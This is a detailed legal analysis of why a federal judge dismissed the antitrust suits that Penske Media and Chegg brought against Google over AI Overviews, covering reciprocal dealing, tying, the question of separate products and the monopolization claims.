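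Google argued that it "cannot force users to click on links." Penske replied that Google didn't have to, and defined its obligation as "to provide search distribution that in fact induces user clicks." This is a fair answer to the point about users' choices. A billboard owner can agree to display a poster even though drivers decide for themselves whether to buy the product. But the billboard contract specifies where the poster will hang and for how long, and Penske's definition includes no comparable terms.

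Google also called its actions "mere unilateral conduct" and cited cases such as *Great Escape v. Union City Body* (1986), in which one company had bought from another only to "maintain good relations." Penske answered that the judges in those cases had full records of evidence, whereas Mehta had to take Penske's allegations as true. It said it had alleged what another court called "a bilateral understanding." Google also described search traffic as a "free service." Penske said that it gave Google its content in return, and it cited an appeals court's observation in Epic Games' suit against Apple that companies may offer a product for free and profit in other ways.

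Penske was right that an agreement does not require money. Two neighbors who trade eggs for firewood have an agreement because both understand that one is given in exchange for the other. Google denied having any such understanding with publishers.

### The steps of the ruling

Mehta sided with Google, writing that the plaintiffs' claims "fail to get out of the starting gate" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*, quoting a Reuters report). *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI* (Singh, 2026) gives the fullest account of his reasoning on reciprocal dealing. Singh thinks publishers have a good case against Google but chose the wrong theories. According to Singh, Mehta ruled that the complaints did not plausibly allege that Google had agreed to provide traffic in exchange for content.

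Bryant quotes Mehta as writing that the publishers had "pleaded only that they have an 'expectation'" of receiving search traffic if they made their content available for free, and that "an expectation is not an agreement."

Mehta put the word "expectation" in quotation marks. Penske had used it in its original complaint, which said that the expectation of receiving readers was "inherent in this value exchange with Google." Penske treated the expectation as part of an exchange and assumed that the exchange was obvious. Mehta accepted that publishers had the expectation but found no facts that turned it into an exchange. His distinction is generally sound. A café beside a railway station may expect customers from every train and plan its business around them, but the railway has not agreed to deliver them and may move the platform. The comparison is imperfect because the café gives the railway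 nothing, while publishers supply Google with the material that makes its search engine useful.

Penske responded by pointing to the history between Google and publishers. It alleged a "longstanding agreement" under which publishers had let Google index their pages in return for readers. In the part of its brief about refusals to deal, it also described an extended course of dealing in which Google had "solicited" publishers' content before changing the terms. A course of dealing is a pattern of past transactions between the same parties, and lawyers often use one to show what the parties to a contract meant by it. But two companies can behave in the same way for decades because it suits them both, and each may remain free to stop. Mehta had Penske's allegations before him and still found only an expectation, not an agreement.

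Penske also weakened this argument by accusing Google of "unilaterally revising the terms." That wording suited the refusal-to-deal argument, which depends on one firm abandoning an earlier practice. It fits poorly with a section 1 claim, which required Penske to show that Google and publishers had agreed to the revised terms.

Singh adds that Google does not promise publishers any particular amount of traffic, so a site that appears in the results may receive a great deal, a little or none. Singh reports this as part of the ruling on tying, but it is equally relevant to whether Google had agreed to anything. The lack of a promised amount should not by itself rule out an agreement. An estate agent, for example, can agree to market a house without promising a buyer or a price, but still takes on a duty to try. Mehta found no similar commitment by Google.

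He wrote that sending readers to websites is "simply how a general search engine works." A search engine that did not link to other sites would be of little use, so Google has reason to send readers to Penske whether or not it owes Penske anything. It sends readers to a hobbyist's website on the same basis, even if the hobbyist has never thought about Google. The visits to *Rolling Stone* are therefore weak evidence of a deal, because they would have happened without one.

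### Whether the court required a formal contract

The statement that publishers lost because they had "no formal bargain" with Google summarizes the holding, but the phrase does not appear in the passages of the ruling quoted in the press. Rao's report that the lawsuits "weren't based on a formal agreement" is also a paraphrase. The word "formal" matters because a rule that section 1 applies only to formal contracts would exclude the tacit agreements that courts have long recognized.

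The words Bryant quotes do not require a formal agreement. Mehta contrasted an agreement with an expectation, and an informal understanding is more than an expectation. In Singh's account, the missing fact is likewise that Google "agreed to provide" traffic, and Singh does not specify what form this had to take. Any real commitment by Google, even a tacit one, would probably have been enough for this element. It is harder to say how much evidence of a tacit commitment Mehta would have wanted, because he found none that counted.

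Mehta had come closer to describing an exchange in March 2026, when he dismissed the suit by two newspaper publishers. He wrote that the arrangement they alleged was more accurately "a sale of one product conditioned on the reciprocal supply of another," according to Press Gazette. This must have encouraged Penske, whose leading claim was for reciprocal dealing. But Mehta was explaining why the newspapers' allegation did not describe tying, and he could do that without deciding whether the facts made it plausible that Google had agreed to such an arrangement.

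### Two possible agreements

Penske described two different exchanges in its filings and switched between them with little warning. In the heading of the key passage in its brief, Penske says it will show an agreement "exchanging publisher data for search referral traffic." In the first sentence under that heading, it says that Google coerces it to supply content for other uses "as a condition of being included in its search index." The first exchange is content for search in return for traffic, while the second is content for AI in return for a place in the index.

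| | Content for traffic | AI use for a place in the index |
|---|---|---|
| What the publisher gives | Pages that Google can search and list | Permission to use those pages for AI training and grounding |
| What Google gives | Visits from people who search | Continued listing in its results |
| Who decides whether the publisher gets it | Users, by clicking | Google |
| Main evidence | Google's public statements about sending traffic | One crawler for both uses, and no way to refuse only the AI use |
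| What Penske said about it | A fair bargain that had lasted for years | An unlawful demand backed by monopoly power |

In the passage that Bryant quotes, Mehta wrote about publishers who expect "search traffic" in exchange for their content. Singh likewise reports that Mehta found no agreement by Google to provide traffic. Neither account mentions a separate ruling on whether Google and publishers had agreed to exchange AI use of content for a place in the search index. Mehta may have thought one unnecessary, because Penske had named search referral traffic as the product that Google supplied under the arrangement it called unlawful. If Google never agreed to supply that traffic, the claim as Penske framed it could not succeed.

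The reasons he gave are much less convincing when applied to the index. Google's point about users' choices does not apply, because no user decides whether *Variety* appears in Google's index. The lack of a specified amount of traffic also matters less, since a business that buys an entry in a printed directory gets something definite even though the directory's publisher promises no telephone calls. And the observation about how a search engine works explains only why Google copies pages and links to them, not why a publisher that wants a link must also let Google write a summary from its article. Singh treats indexing and AI use as two distinct purposes for which Google acquires content, and uses this distinction to propose a new theory of tying.

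Google could have replied that it promises no website a place in its index or any visits. It could also have argued that AI Overviews are now part of how its search engine works, so a publisher that asks to appear in search gets the one thing it asked for. A harder objection for Penske to answer is that Google may simply have adopted a policy and stuck to it, as Colgate did with its dealers.

### Whether a publisher accepts by staying open

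An agreement to exchange AI use for indexing would also need the publisher's acceptance, which can be silent. A driver who takes a ticket at a parking garage and leaves his car there accepts the posted price. On that view, Penske accepted Google's terms when it learned that Google would use its pages in AI Overviews, kept its sites open to Googlebot and continued to receive readers from the results. Its unwillingness would not matter, because courts have treated coerced compliance as agreement in cases such as *Perma Life*. In his September 2025 decision in the government's case, Mehta himself wrote that publishers have "little choice but to allow Google to crawl their content," which means that they do allow it, though under pressure.

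Unlike the driver, who acts by parking, Penske did nothing new. Its sites were open to Googlebot long before AI Overviews existed. Google indexes any site that does not block its crawler, so *Variety* gives Google the same signal as a blog abandoned in 2015. It would be odd to say that the blog's owner agreed to new terms when AI Overviews arrived, and a theory of acceptance that includes that owner is probably too broad.

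Penske's own complaint made acceptance harder to find. Penske said in the opening paragraph that Google republishes its content "without permission," and later called this "misappropriation." A judge may reasonably ask how a publisher that gave no permission entered into an agreement. Penske could answer that permission extracted by a monopolist still counts as assent under section 1, even though it is worthless to the publisher. The law supports that answer where the weaker party has signed something or taken some other action. Leaving a website unchanged is weak evidence of assent, willing or unwilling.

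Penske also argued that Google had "forced publishers across the industry to agree to these terms," and that this was the "combination" that section 1 forbids. The number of publishers matters to the harm, but it does little to prove agreement. Ten thousand open websites are as ambiguous as one, since each owner might have kept its site open just to be found.

In the dry ice sale in *General Dynamics*, nobody stated a condition, but a salesman had spoken to a particular customer, Shell, which then placed an order. By contrast, when Penske argued that it had pleaded an agreement, it pointed to no such conversation with Google and no change in its own conduct.

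### What could have filled the gap

Several kinds of fact would have put Penske in a better position:

- A message in which Google told Penske that its magazines would stay in the index as long as it permitted AI use, followed by a reply from Penske that it would comply.
- Terms for website owners in which Google undertook to list the pages of any site that admitted its crawler for both purposes.
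- A negotiation in which Penske asked to keep its articles out of AI Overviews, Google refused, and Penske dropped the request so that it could stay in search.

The last of these seems the most realistic, and it would have fitted Penske's account of coercion. It would have shown Google seeking Penske's acceptance and Penske giving it, which is roughly what the Supreme Court required in *Monsanto*. Google's internal documents from April 2024, with their "hard red line," are good evidence of a deliberate policy, but they don't show an agreement, because a firm can adopt a policy without anyone outside agreeing to it.

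Penske asked for permission to amend its complaint again if Mehta was inclined to dismiss any of its claims. It argued that new information about AI's effect on publishers kept emerging and that the market for licensing content to AI companies was maturing (PPC Land, 2026). Such facts could strengthen Penske's case on its losses and the price of its content, but they would not show that Google had committed itself to anything.

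Penske could not easily blame this gap on the early stage of the case. Plaintiffs who allege a secret conspiracy among other companies often need the defendants' files to prove it, and they can fairly complain when a judge dismisses their suit before they have seen those files. But Penske alleged an agreement that it was itself part of. If Google had offered Penske terms and Penske had accepted them, Penske would have had its own record of the exchange.

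That is a large part of the best case for Mehta's ruling. The rest is that either company could have walked away. Penske could have blocked Googlebot at any time in the past twenty years, and Google could have dropped *Variety* from its results. Both would have suffered, Penske far more, but it is hard to name a promise that either would have broken. If mutual benefit were enough to make an agreement, almost every free internet service would have an agreement with each of its users, and every redesign would be a joint act under section 1.

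Penske's best reply is that a shared understanding about what each party will do is enough for an agreement under section 1, so whether Google broke a promise is the wrong test. Companies that fix prices have such an agreement, even though they can abandon the scheme whenever they like and no court would enforce it. Google had written down what it gives websites and what it gets from them, and had called this a fair exchange. Penske says Google invited publishers to take part on that basis and that they did so for years. Because a judge must draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favor, Mehta could have inferred a shared understanding from those facts and left Google to disprove it with evidence. His ruling on the old exchange of content for traffic therefore seems open to real doubt.

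Penske had the least evidence for the new exchange. The public statements it relied on describe links, previews and visits, and Google does not ask in any of them for content to use in AI as a condition of being listed. The statements are evidence of a bargain that Penske considered fair, but Penske needed evidence that publishers and Google had agreed to the exchange it was suing over.

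## Why the tying claims failed

Tying claims let publishers challenge the same pressure without proving that Google owed them anything in return. According to Singh, tying depends on whether a company makes access to one product conditional on accepting another, not on whether two parties agreed to exchange products. Penske also brought its tying claim under section 2 of the Sherman Act, which does not require an agreement. Mehta still rejected every version of the tie that publishers presented to him in 2026, and he rejected at least one for reasons unrelated to the lack of an agreement with publishers.

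### The elements of a tie

A printer maker that sells its printers only to customers who also buy its ink is tying the ink to the printer. Some customers want the printer badly enough to accept ink they would rather have bought elsewhere, and competing ink makers lose those sales however good their ink is. Penske Media listed four things that a plaintiff must show to win under the per se rule:

1. The tying product (the printer) and the tied product (the ink) are separate products.
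2. The seller has market power in the tying product.
3. Customers have no choice but to take the tied product from the same seller. This is the conditioning element, which courts often call coercion.
4. The arrangement forecloses a substantial volume of commerce in the tied product, which means that it closes off sales rivals could have competed for.

The fourth element is more demanding under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to show that the tie substantially impeded competition. Penske noted that Google had not challenged the second element.

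The first element is the hardest to apply, because almost anything can be described as a bundle. Courts use a test from *Jefferson Parish Hospital v. Hyde* (1984). A hospital near New Orleans had given one firm the exclusive right to provide anesthesia in its operating rooms, so patients who had surgery there had to use that firm's anesthesiologists. Edwin Hyde, an anesthesiologist whom the hospital had turned away, sued. The hospital argued that it provided a single package of services. The Supreme Court said that the answer depended on "the character of the demand for the two items", not on how they work together. Patients and surgeons often asked for a particular anesthesiologist, so anesthesia was a separate product, even though few people would have surgery without it. Hyde still lost, because 70% of patients in the area went to other hospitals and this one had too little market power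 to force the firm's services on patients.

Software is harder, because developers keep adding functions to their products that people used to get elsewhere. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), the government challenged Microsoft's refusal to license Windows without its web browser. The D.C. Circuit, whose decisions bind Mehta, kept the test of separate demand and added an indirect way of applying it. Without convincing direct evidence of separate demand, a court can check whether smaller competitors also bundle the two items. If all of them do, the items are one product.

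The D.C. Circuit also faulted the test for looking backward. When a company first builds a browser into an operating system, people have been getting the two separately, so a court will tend to find two products even if the combination is a real improvement. That is why the judges applied the rule of reason to software platforms such as Windows. They sent the claim back to the trial court without holding that Windows and the browser were one product, and the government then dropped the claim.

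Publishers' suits paired the products in three ways. Singh has since proposed a fourth.

| Tying product | Tied product | Who receives the tied product | Who pleaded it as a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search traffic | Content for AI training and grounding | Google | Chegg and, by Singh's account, Penske |
| Search traffic | News content for republishing and AI training | Google | Two newspaper companies, in *Helena World Chronicle v. Google* |
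| Google Search | AI Overviews | People who search | Penske |
| A place in the search index | Permission to use content for AI | Google | Nobody |

### Search traffic conditioned on AI use

Penske's reciprocal dealing claim centered on an exchange of search traffic for AI use of content. Singh describes this exchange as a tie that both Chegg and Penske alleged. In arguing reciprocal dealing, Penske's brief did call the two sides of the exchange "tying" and "tied", with the words in quotation marks, but the claim Penske labeled as tying was about AI Overviews. The label made little difference, because Mehta rejected the arrangement under both doctrines.

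According to Singh, Mehta rejected the tie because Google does not promise or "condition" any particular amount of traffic. His finding that publishers had only an expectation of visits also depended on the lack of a commitment from Google to deliver them. Without that commitment, there is no agreement for reciprocal dealing and, in Mehta's view, no defined product that Google gives to publishers who accept its terms and withholds from those who refuse.

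The reasoning is weaker for tying than for reciprocal dealing. A nightclub can require jackets without promising to admit everyone who wears one. Google could likewise require publishers to allow AI use of their content in order to get search traffic, without guaranteeing traffic to those that do. Suppose three websites get 3,000, 30 and no visits a month from Google, and all three block Googlebot to stay out of AI Overviews. The first loses 3,000 visits, the second loses 30, and the third loses only the chance of getting any. Google applied the same condition to all three, even though their traffic was never predictable.

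Strictly, though, a publisher that blocks the crawler loses its place in the index, and it loses visits only as a result. Chegg and Penske named traffic as the tying product, so their claim again depended on something that users control. Singh thinks the main difficulty in all three suits was identifying the right products.

### The *Helena World* ruling

Mehta had already considered a very similar tie in *Helena World Chronicle v. Google*. In his *Memorandum Opinion* of 20 March 2026 for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, he dismissed a proposed class action by Helena World Chronicle, which publishes two news sites in Arkansas, and Emmerich Newspapers, which publishes 22 from Mississippi.

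Penske's complaint named search traffic as the tying product and news content as the tied product. When Google moved to dismiss, Penske's lawyers conceded that they had "inartfully pled" the claim and said they had meant that Google tied AI Overviews to Search. A plaintiff can't rewrite its complaint in a brief, so Judge Mehta treated the original claim as abandoned. He ruled on it anyway, along with the new version and a third that he thought the lawyers had intended, in which the tied product was Google's chatbot Gemini. He held that none of the three described a tying arrangement.

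In an ordinary tie, the customer gets both products from the seller, as with a printer and its ink. The newspapers instead described traffic going from Google to them and news content going from them to Google. "If anything," Mehta wrote, Google was the one "buying" the supposed tied product. He contrasted the case with *Fotobom Media v. Google*, in which he had let a tying claim proceed in 2024. There, phone makers and carriers wanted a bundle of essential Google apps and allegedly had to preload Google's keyboard as well, so they took both products from Google. The Gemini version of the claim failed for the same reason, since the newspapers took nothing from Gemini and complained that it drew readers away from them.

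In a footnote, Mehta doubted that the arrangement would harm competition even if it were a tie. When a company requires its customers to supply it with something, the danger is that rivals that want the same thing won't be able to get enough of it. But publishers can supply the same article to Google and its rivals, and Mehta pointed out that Bing and DuckDuckGo could acquire the newspapers' content just as Google did. In *Betaseed*, by contrast, the affected rival was a seller, a competing seed merchant that lost the farmers' orders.

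In another footnote, Mehta said he accepted the newspapers' description of an exchange only to analyze their tying claim. Elsewhere in the opinion, he wrote that Google generally does not pay to crawl websites, "in dollars or in kind with search traffic," and that news sites make their content available "in the hope" that people will click on their links. The newspapers had called this a "transactional arrangement," which he dismissed as a legal conclusion. He said much the same of Penske's "expectation" six months later in the September ruling.

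Mehta said that what publishers called a tie looked more like reciprocal supply, but when they pleaded reciprocal supply, he said Google had not agreed to supply anything. These answers are consistent because he had never accepted that the exchange existed, but together they leave publishers few ways to sue over traffic. Chegg and Penske saw this danger and asked for a hearing in May, arguing that their claims differed from the newspapers' "in outcome-determinative ways," according to MLex's *Chegg, Penske Media seek oral argument on Google's motions to dismiss* (2026). Unlike the newspapers, they had pleaded reciprocal dealing, but they relied on much the same account of how publishers and Google deal with each other.

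The newspapers' other claims failed for different reasons. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that they lacked antitrust standing to bring the claims concerning the search market. The newspapers first described themselves as suppliers to Google. A supplier can sue when buyers conspire to push down the price they pay, but usually not when competition has weakened in the market where its customer sells. The newspapers had lost readers and licensing fees as publishers, but Mehta saw no injury to them in the search engine market. They also described themselves as purchasers of search traffic. Mehta found no purchase, and he could not see how traffic could be both what they bought from Google and what Google gave them in return for their content.

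The plaintiffs also accused Google of monopolizing online news. They calculated its market share at 66% by counting every visit to Google, YouTube and Gemini as a visit to a news site. Mehta noted that this included visits to YouTube to watch an old music video, and called the inference "utterly fanciful." They had also weakened this claim by describing online news as relatively easy to enter. Their challenge to Google's purchases of Android, YouTube and DeepMind, the most recent of which was in 2014, failed partly because they sued too late. A claim over Google's search deal with Apple failed for lack of standing.

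### AI Overviews as a separate product

The claim that Penske itself called tying involves a different customer, the person who searches. Google supplies that person with both Search and AI Overviews, so it is clearly the supplier here, not the buyer. The claim also doesn't require any agreement between Google and publishers. It failed because Mehta held that Penske had not plausibly alleged two separate products, and it would have failed for the same reason even if Google had signed a contract guaranteeing Penske a million visits a month.

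Penske Media argued that people use search engines and AI Overviews for different purposes, because a search engine sends users to other websites to explore a subject, while an AI Overview gives them a summary and is designed to keep them on Google's page. Penske also said companies already supply the two separately. For years Google offered search as ten blue links with no AI answers, and its AI Mode now provides AI answers without the usual results page. OpenAI and most of Google's other competitors in generative AI do not offer a general search engine. Google replied that AI Overviews are a feature of its search engine and that other search companies bundle AI answers too. Penske said this was a factual dispute that Mehta could not resolve on a motion to dismiss.

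In March, Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found it "hard to imagine" demand for one type of search result separate from demand for Google Search as a whole. A results page may contain ordinary links, advertisements, specialized results and AI Overviews. Mehta wrote that if AI Overviews were a separate product, potentially every other type of result would be one too.

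Mehta's concern is reasonable, but it does not fully answer Penske. Independent companies offer weather forecasts, dictionaries, currency converters and maps, and people clearly want them separately from a search engine. Under a strict test of separate demand, one results page could therefore count as dozens of ties. But the D.C. Circuit faced a similar problem in *Microsoft*, and it kept integrated products subject to tying law while requiring judges to weigh the effects of integration. Penske had pleaded its claim under the rule of reason as well as the per se rule, so Mehta could have found it plausible that there were two products and still required proof that combining them did more harm than good.

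Penske's evidence was weaker on the product it had named. Penske quoted Mehta's statements that generative AI products had become a "competitive threat" to traditional search engines and that search and generative AI "are not completely interchangeable." These statements fit chatbots better than summaries on a search page. In March Mehta had said that Gemini "may very well be a separate product," since Google launched it to compete with ChatGPT and people use chatbots for things that search engines cannot do. He described AI Overviews as a search feature built on a related model. ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users are good evidence of demand for chatbots, but weaker evidence that anyone wants AI Overviews without Google Search.

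The history of Google's results page also counts against Penske. *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google*, a law review article by Singh and the Yale economist Fiona Scott Morton (2025), traces Google's efforts to keep users on its own page back to the answer boxes it introduced in 2006. It also cites an industry analysis that found that in 80% of cases Google had shown a Featured Snippet before AI Overviews arrived. For those searches, the page of ten plain links that Penske described was already gone, and an AI Overview replaced an older kind of answer.

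AI Mode is better evidence for Penske, because it shows that Google can offer written answers without ordinary results. Penske also cited DuckDuckGo, which lets people turn off its AI features and acknowledges that "not everyone wants AI." Under *Microsoft*, a competitor that sells two items separately can help show that they are separate products. But Google could also cite DuckDuckGo as a company that bundles the two, because it combines AI answers with search unless a user opts out. The opt-out also shows that some people want search without AI answers, whereas the test mainly concerns demand for the tied product, here AI Overviews.

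Penske also argued the remaining elements, but the claim failed once Mehta found only one product. On foreclosure, Penske cited a projection that AI Overviews would cost online publishers up to $2 billion in advertising revenue, and a Similarweb figure that 83% of searches with an AI Overview end without a click. Google objected that Penske had defined the online publishing market too broadly. On coercion, Google cited cases in which customers could buy the main product alone, including one about HP printers whose buyers did not have to buy HP ink. Penske replied that nobody can use Google Search and decline AI Overviews. That seems right as a description of the product, and a California court had recently supported the argument.

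### Yelp's tying claim against Google

Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, sued Google in 2024, alleging that Google uses its power in general search to push people toward its own local results, such as lists of nearby restaurants. In April 2025, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the Northern District of California dismissed Yelp's tying claim but let Yelp revise it. She found that Yelp had brought the claim too late, according to MLex's *Yelp's US tying claim against Google survives motion to dismiss* (2025).

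Yelp's revised claim focused on searches that end without a click. When someone looks for a plumber, Google often shows its own local listings in a large box near the top of the page. Many people read the box and leave, having used Google's local search without choosing it. On 22 October 2025 van Keulen allowed the claim to proceed. Courthouse News' *Yelp can proceed with 'tying' claim in antitrust case against Google* (2025) quotes her as finding "nothing inherently incognizable" about a tie in which the second product arrives automatically with the first. She also accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that Google's terms of service coerce users by prohibiting them from tampering with the results page to remove the box.

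Penske adapted both points to AI Overviews. They appear automatically, the same terms of service prevent users from removing them, and many people read them without clicking on anything. Penske argued that users were therefore "coerced into consuming" AI Overviews, as Yelp's users allegedly were with local results. Van Keulen's ruling gave Penske a good answer to Google's argument that nobody is forced to buy a free feature.

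The *Yelp* ruling helped Penske less with the element on which it lost, whether Search and AI Overviews were separate products. Penske cited *Yelp* for the general form of its claim and for coercion, but relied on other decisions for that element. Yelp had an easier case because people visit its local search service directly, which makes separate demand for local search easy to see. Penske publishes articles that compete with AI Overviews for readers, but it does not offer a service that summarizes Google's results.

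The two judges' reasoning is still hard to reconcile. Mehta listed specialized results alongside AI Overviews when he warned against treating every type of result as a product, and the local results in Yelp's case are specialized results. If demand for Google Search includes demand for everything on the page, Yelp's tying claim looks doubtful too. Van Keulen's ruling does not bind Mehta, and it decided only that Yelp's claim was plausible, so Yelp still has to prove the tie. According to PYMNTS, she later barred Google from relitigating certain findings from the government's case, including its monopoly power in general search.

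### A tie between indexing and AI use

Singh argues instead that Google acquires publishers' content for two distinct purposes, to index it for search and to train and ground AI models. Google will take the content for indexing only if it may also use it for AI. Singh and Scott Morton argue that this condition is illegal tying under section 2, and they combine the tying claim with a claim that Google abuses its power as a buyer of content.

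None of the three suits pleaded this as tying. Penske came closest, because its brief complained that publishers had to supply content for AI as a condition of appearing in the index. But it put that complaint under reciprocal dealing and named search traffic as the product Google was withholding. The newspapers alleged that they would lose prominent positions in Google's results if they opted out of AI use, but their tying claim also named traffic. According to Singh, Chegg's did too.

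Singh's version would remove some of the problems that Mehta identified. Google decides whether a page is in its index, so the claim would not depend on how many users click. The two uses are also easier to separate than Search and AI Overviews are. OpenAI pays publishers for AI use without running a search engine like Google's, and search engines indexed websites for decades before anyone wanted to train language models on them. Google itself seems to see the two permissions as distinct, since it has considered separating them. Press Gazette's *How Google forced publishers to accept AI scraping* describes the options in Google's April 2024 slides, which ranged from changing nothing and letting dissatisfied publishers "opt out of indexing," an option the slides called "likely unstable," to the separate choice over grounding that Google ruled out.

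Google would still argue that grounding is part of search. If AI Overviews and Search are one product, as Mehta held, then using an article to write an AI Overview is using it for search, and permission to index would cover both. This argument is less persuasive for training, which can improve models that Google uses elsewhere. It also assumes that a company selling one product must acquire the inputs together. A café sells a ham sandwich as one product, but it buys bread from a baker and ham from a butcher. Similarly, publishers can license indexing and grounding separately even if the results appear on a single page.

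Conditioning would also be in dispute, because publishers can use the "nosnippet" tag to keep their text out of AI Overviews while staying in the index. Google could therefore argue that it does not make indexing conditional on appearing in AI Overviews. But the tag can reduce traffic. Digiday reported that in 2019 Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, put the loss at 45% when results showed only a title, a web address and a thumbnail. Suppose a magazine would get 100,000 visits a month without AI Overviews and gets 80,000 with them. At Walker's rate, using the tag would leave it with 55,000, a further loss of 25,000 visits. A court could reasonably treat such a penalty as a condition.

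Google's position as buyer is a harder obstacle, and it arises however a publisher describes the tie. If a place in the index is a service that Google provides, then Google supplies one thing and receives another, and Mehta's objection in *Helena World* applies again. If indexing is instead something that Google acquires, then Google receives both permissions. The definition that Mehta quoted from an earlier Supreme Court case, *Northern Pacific Railway v. United States* (1958), concerns a seller that makes a buyer purchase a second product, so a court would have to extend it to cover a buyer that makes a seller provide a second product.

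The economic case for doing so is fairly strong. A cannery that is the only buyer of tomatoes in a district could insist on buying them only from growers who also hand over their peppers for nothing. A grower with $50,000 of tomatoes and $8,000 of peppers would give up the peppers, much as a customer with no other source of printers would accept overpriced ink. The cannery and the printer company have the same power and apply the same pressure, except that the cannery is a buyer and the printer company is a seller.

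Once the cannery has the peppers, however, a rival buyer can't get them, and this is the foreclosure that tying law is meant to prevent. Penske can let Google use an article and license the same article to OpenAI the next day. It loses the fee that Google would have had to pay in a competitive market. That loss is real, but it is underpayment rather than foreclosure, and Mehta's footnote in *Helena World* suggests that he would want to know which of Google's rivals had been unable to get the content.

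## The monopolization claims, which did not depend on an agreement

Section 2 of the Sherman Act covers a monopolist that shuts out competitors by acting alone, for example by burning down a rival's warehouse. The lack of an agreement between Google and publishers therefore could not by itself defeat Penske's monopolization claims. Apart from tying, Penske pressed three such claims. Their elements, which *Penske Media* took from earlier decisions, do not include an agreement.

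| Claim | What Penske had to show | Market in which competition allegedly suffered |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly maintenance | Google has monopoly power and keeps it through exclusionary conduct | General search |
| Monopoly leveraging | Google has monopoly power in one market, used it to gain an advantage in another, and caused injury by doing so | Online publishing |
| Attempted monopolization | Google engaged in exclusionary conduct, intended to monopolize, and has a dangerous probability of succeeding | Online publishing |

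The missing agreement could still hurt these claims indirectly. In its brief, Penske relied on "the same facts" to show both reciprocal dealing and the exclusionary conduct element of attempted monopolization. Once Mehta found no reciprocal deal, Penske had to show that Google's policy shut out competitors even if Google had adopted it alone.

Mehta dismissed all three claims, but his reasons are only partly known. 久遠 (2026) reported in the Japanese trade press, in *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下*, that the attempted monopolization claim failed because the market definition was vague. That short summary is the only source for this ground, which Abu-Fadel does not mention. Neither source gives a ground for dismissing the monopoly maintenance or leveraging claims. Penske's brief shows what the two sides argued about those claims, but not which arguments persuaded Mehta.

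### How free content might protect a search monopoly

Mehta had found in 2024 that Google had a monopoly in search, so the dispute over monopoly maintenance was about whether Google's conduct was exclusionary. Penske argued that Google's free use of publishers' work raises the relative costs of competitors that must buy licenses and makes it harder for new companies to enter the market.

Suppose Google and a smaller search company each earn $100 million a year from AI answers and spend $70 million running the service. The smaller company also pays publishers $20 million, while Google pays them nothing. That leaves Google with $30 million to spend on improvements and the smaller company with $10 million.

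Google answered that antitrust law encourages companies to lower their costs, and that Google had not stopped any rival search engine from getting the same content for free. It also argued, according to The Fashion Law, that a publisher can license one article to any number of buyers, and that Penske's complaint described a booming market for such licenses.

These answers expose a weakness in Penske's theory. If a court made Google pay $20 million too, the smaller company would still owe its own $20 million. Its competitor would have less money to spend, but its own access to content would not improve. Penske replied that courts welcome lower costs only when they lead to more competition, better products and lower prices. It took this point from a case Google had cited, in which Philadelphia taxi companies lost an antitrust suit against Uber. Penske also argued that it did not have to show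 that rivals were completely excluded. Under *Microsoft*, conduct is anticompetitive if it substantially protects a firm's market power by some means other than competition on the merits.

A relative cost advantage could meet that definition if it were large enough to matter. Google's advertising revenue was $146 billion in 2021. If it paid 100 publishers $30 million each, a price in the range reported for OpenAI's licenses, the $3 billion total would be about 2% of that revenue. Such payments could transform a magazine company's finances but do little to weaken Google's dominance in search.

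Penske also alleged that Google was making search worse. It argued that publishers that lose income produce less good work, which leaves Google with poorer material for its search results and AI answers. Google called this "sky-is-falling hyperbole," and Penske said it was ordinary supply and demand. The prediction is plausible, but it describes harm to search users more than a way of keeping competitors out, because a rival search engine would have to index the same poorer material.

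Google had a motive to protect its position. In *The Antitrust Case Against AI Overviews*, Singh argues that AI answer engines are fast replacing search engines as the gateway to the internet and that Google is trying to avoid becoming redundant. But a company can respond to that threat by improving its product, and Google said AI Overviews did improve it.

Product improvement is not a complete defense. In *Microsoft*, the D.C. Circuit held that several of Microsoft's design choices were exclusionary, including leaving its browser out of the Windows utility for removing programs. Microsoft offered no good reason for that choice, whereas AI Overviews plainly provide some benefit to people who want a quick answer. Penske said it objected only to Google's use of monopoly power to obtain content for the feature, not to the feature itself, and that any benefit to users was a factual question for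 later in the case.

Abu-Fadel reports that Mehta was not "unsympathetic" to publishers but thought antitrust law could not replace lawmakers' power to address economic harm from innovation. This suggests he saw the publishers' losses as at least partly a result of innovation. Abu-Fadel does not link the remark to any particular claim.

### Google's freedom to set its own terms

Google also argued that it did not have to index publishers' pages on the terms they preferred. It relied on *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). Federal telecommunications law required Verizon to let competitors such as AT&T use its local telephone network. An AT&T customer alleged that Verizon had filled competitors' orders for access late or badly to keep customers from switching to them. The Supreme Court held that giving rivals too little help does not in itself violate section 2. It reasoned that firms might invest less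 if they had to share what they built, and that judges are poorly placed to set the price and other terms on which competitors deal with each other.

The best-known exception comes from *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller company owned the fourth. For years they had offered a joint ticket covering all four. The larger company ended the arrangement and then refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a jury verdict against the larger company, which had given up sales its customers wanted. The jury could conclude that it did so to harm its competitor.

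Penske Media replied that *Trinko* did not apply because Google had not refused to deal with it. Google still listed Penske's pages, but on the condition that it could also use them for AI. Penske cited two decisions, neither of them binding on Mehta. In *Chase Manufacturing v. Johns Manville* (2023), the dominant maker of a type of pipe insulation allegedly threatened to stop supplying distributors that bought from a new competitor. The Tenth Circuit held that the trial judge should have looked at the practical effect of the threats instead of treating them as a simple refusal to deal. The other decision, Judge Leonie Brinkema's 2025 ruling against Google over its advertising technology, rejected a very similar defense.

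The difference between a condition and a refusal can be partly a matter of wording. A landlord who rents only to tenants who buy his insurance is also refusing to rent to everyone else. But the condition can take business from other insurers, so courts may examine it separately from the landlord's right to choose his tenants. In Penske's case, content for AI was the equivalent of the insurance. Penske's answer to *Trinko* was therefore strongest if Google's condition had harmed competition for that content, but Google said its rivals were buying such content.

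The relief that publishers might win strengthens Google's argument. An order ending the condition would require Google to serve them on terms it had rejected, by indexing their pages without using them for AI. But the judge would not have to set a price, though he might have to if he ordered a telephone company to share its network. If Penske won only damages, Google could in theory keep its terms, although a court would have to estimate what the content was worth.

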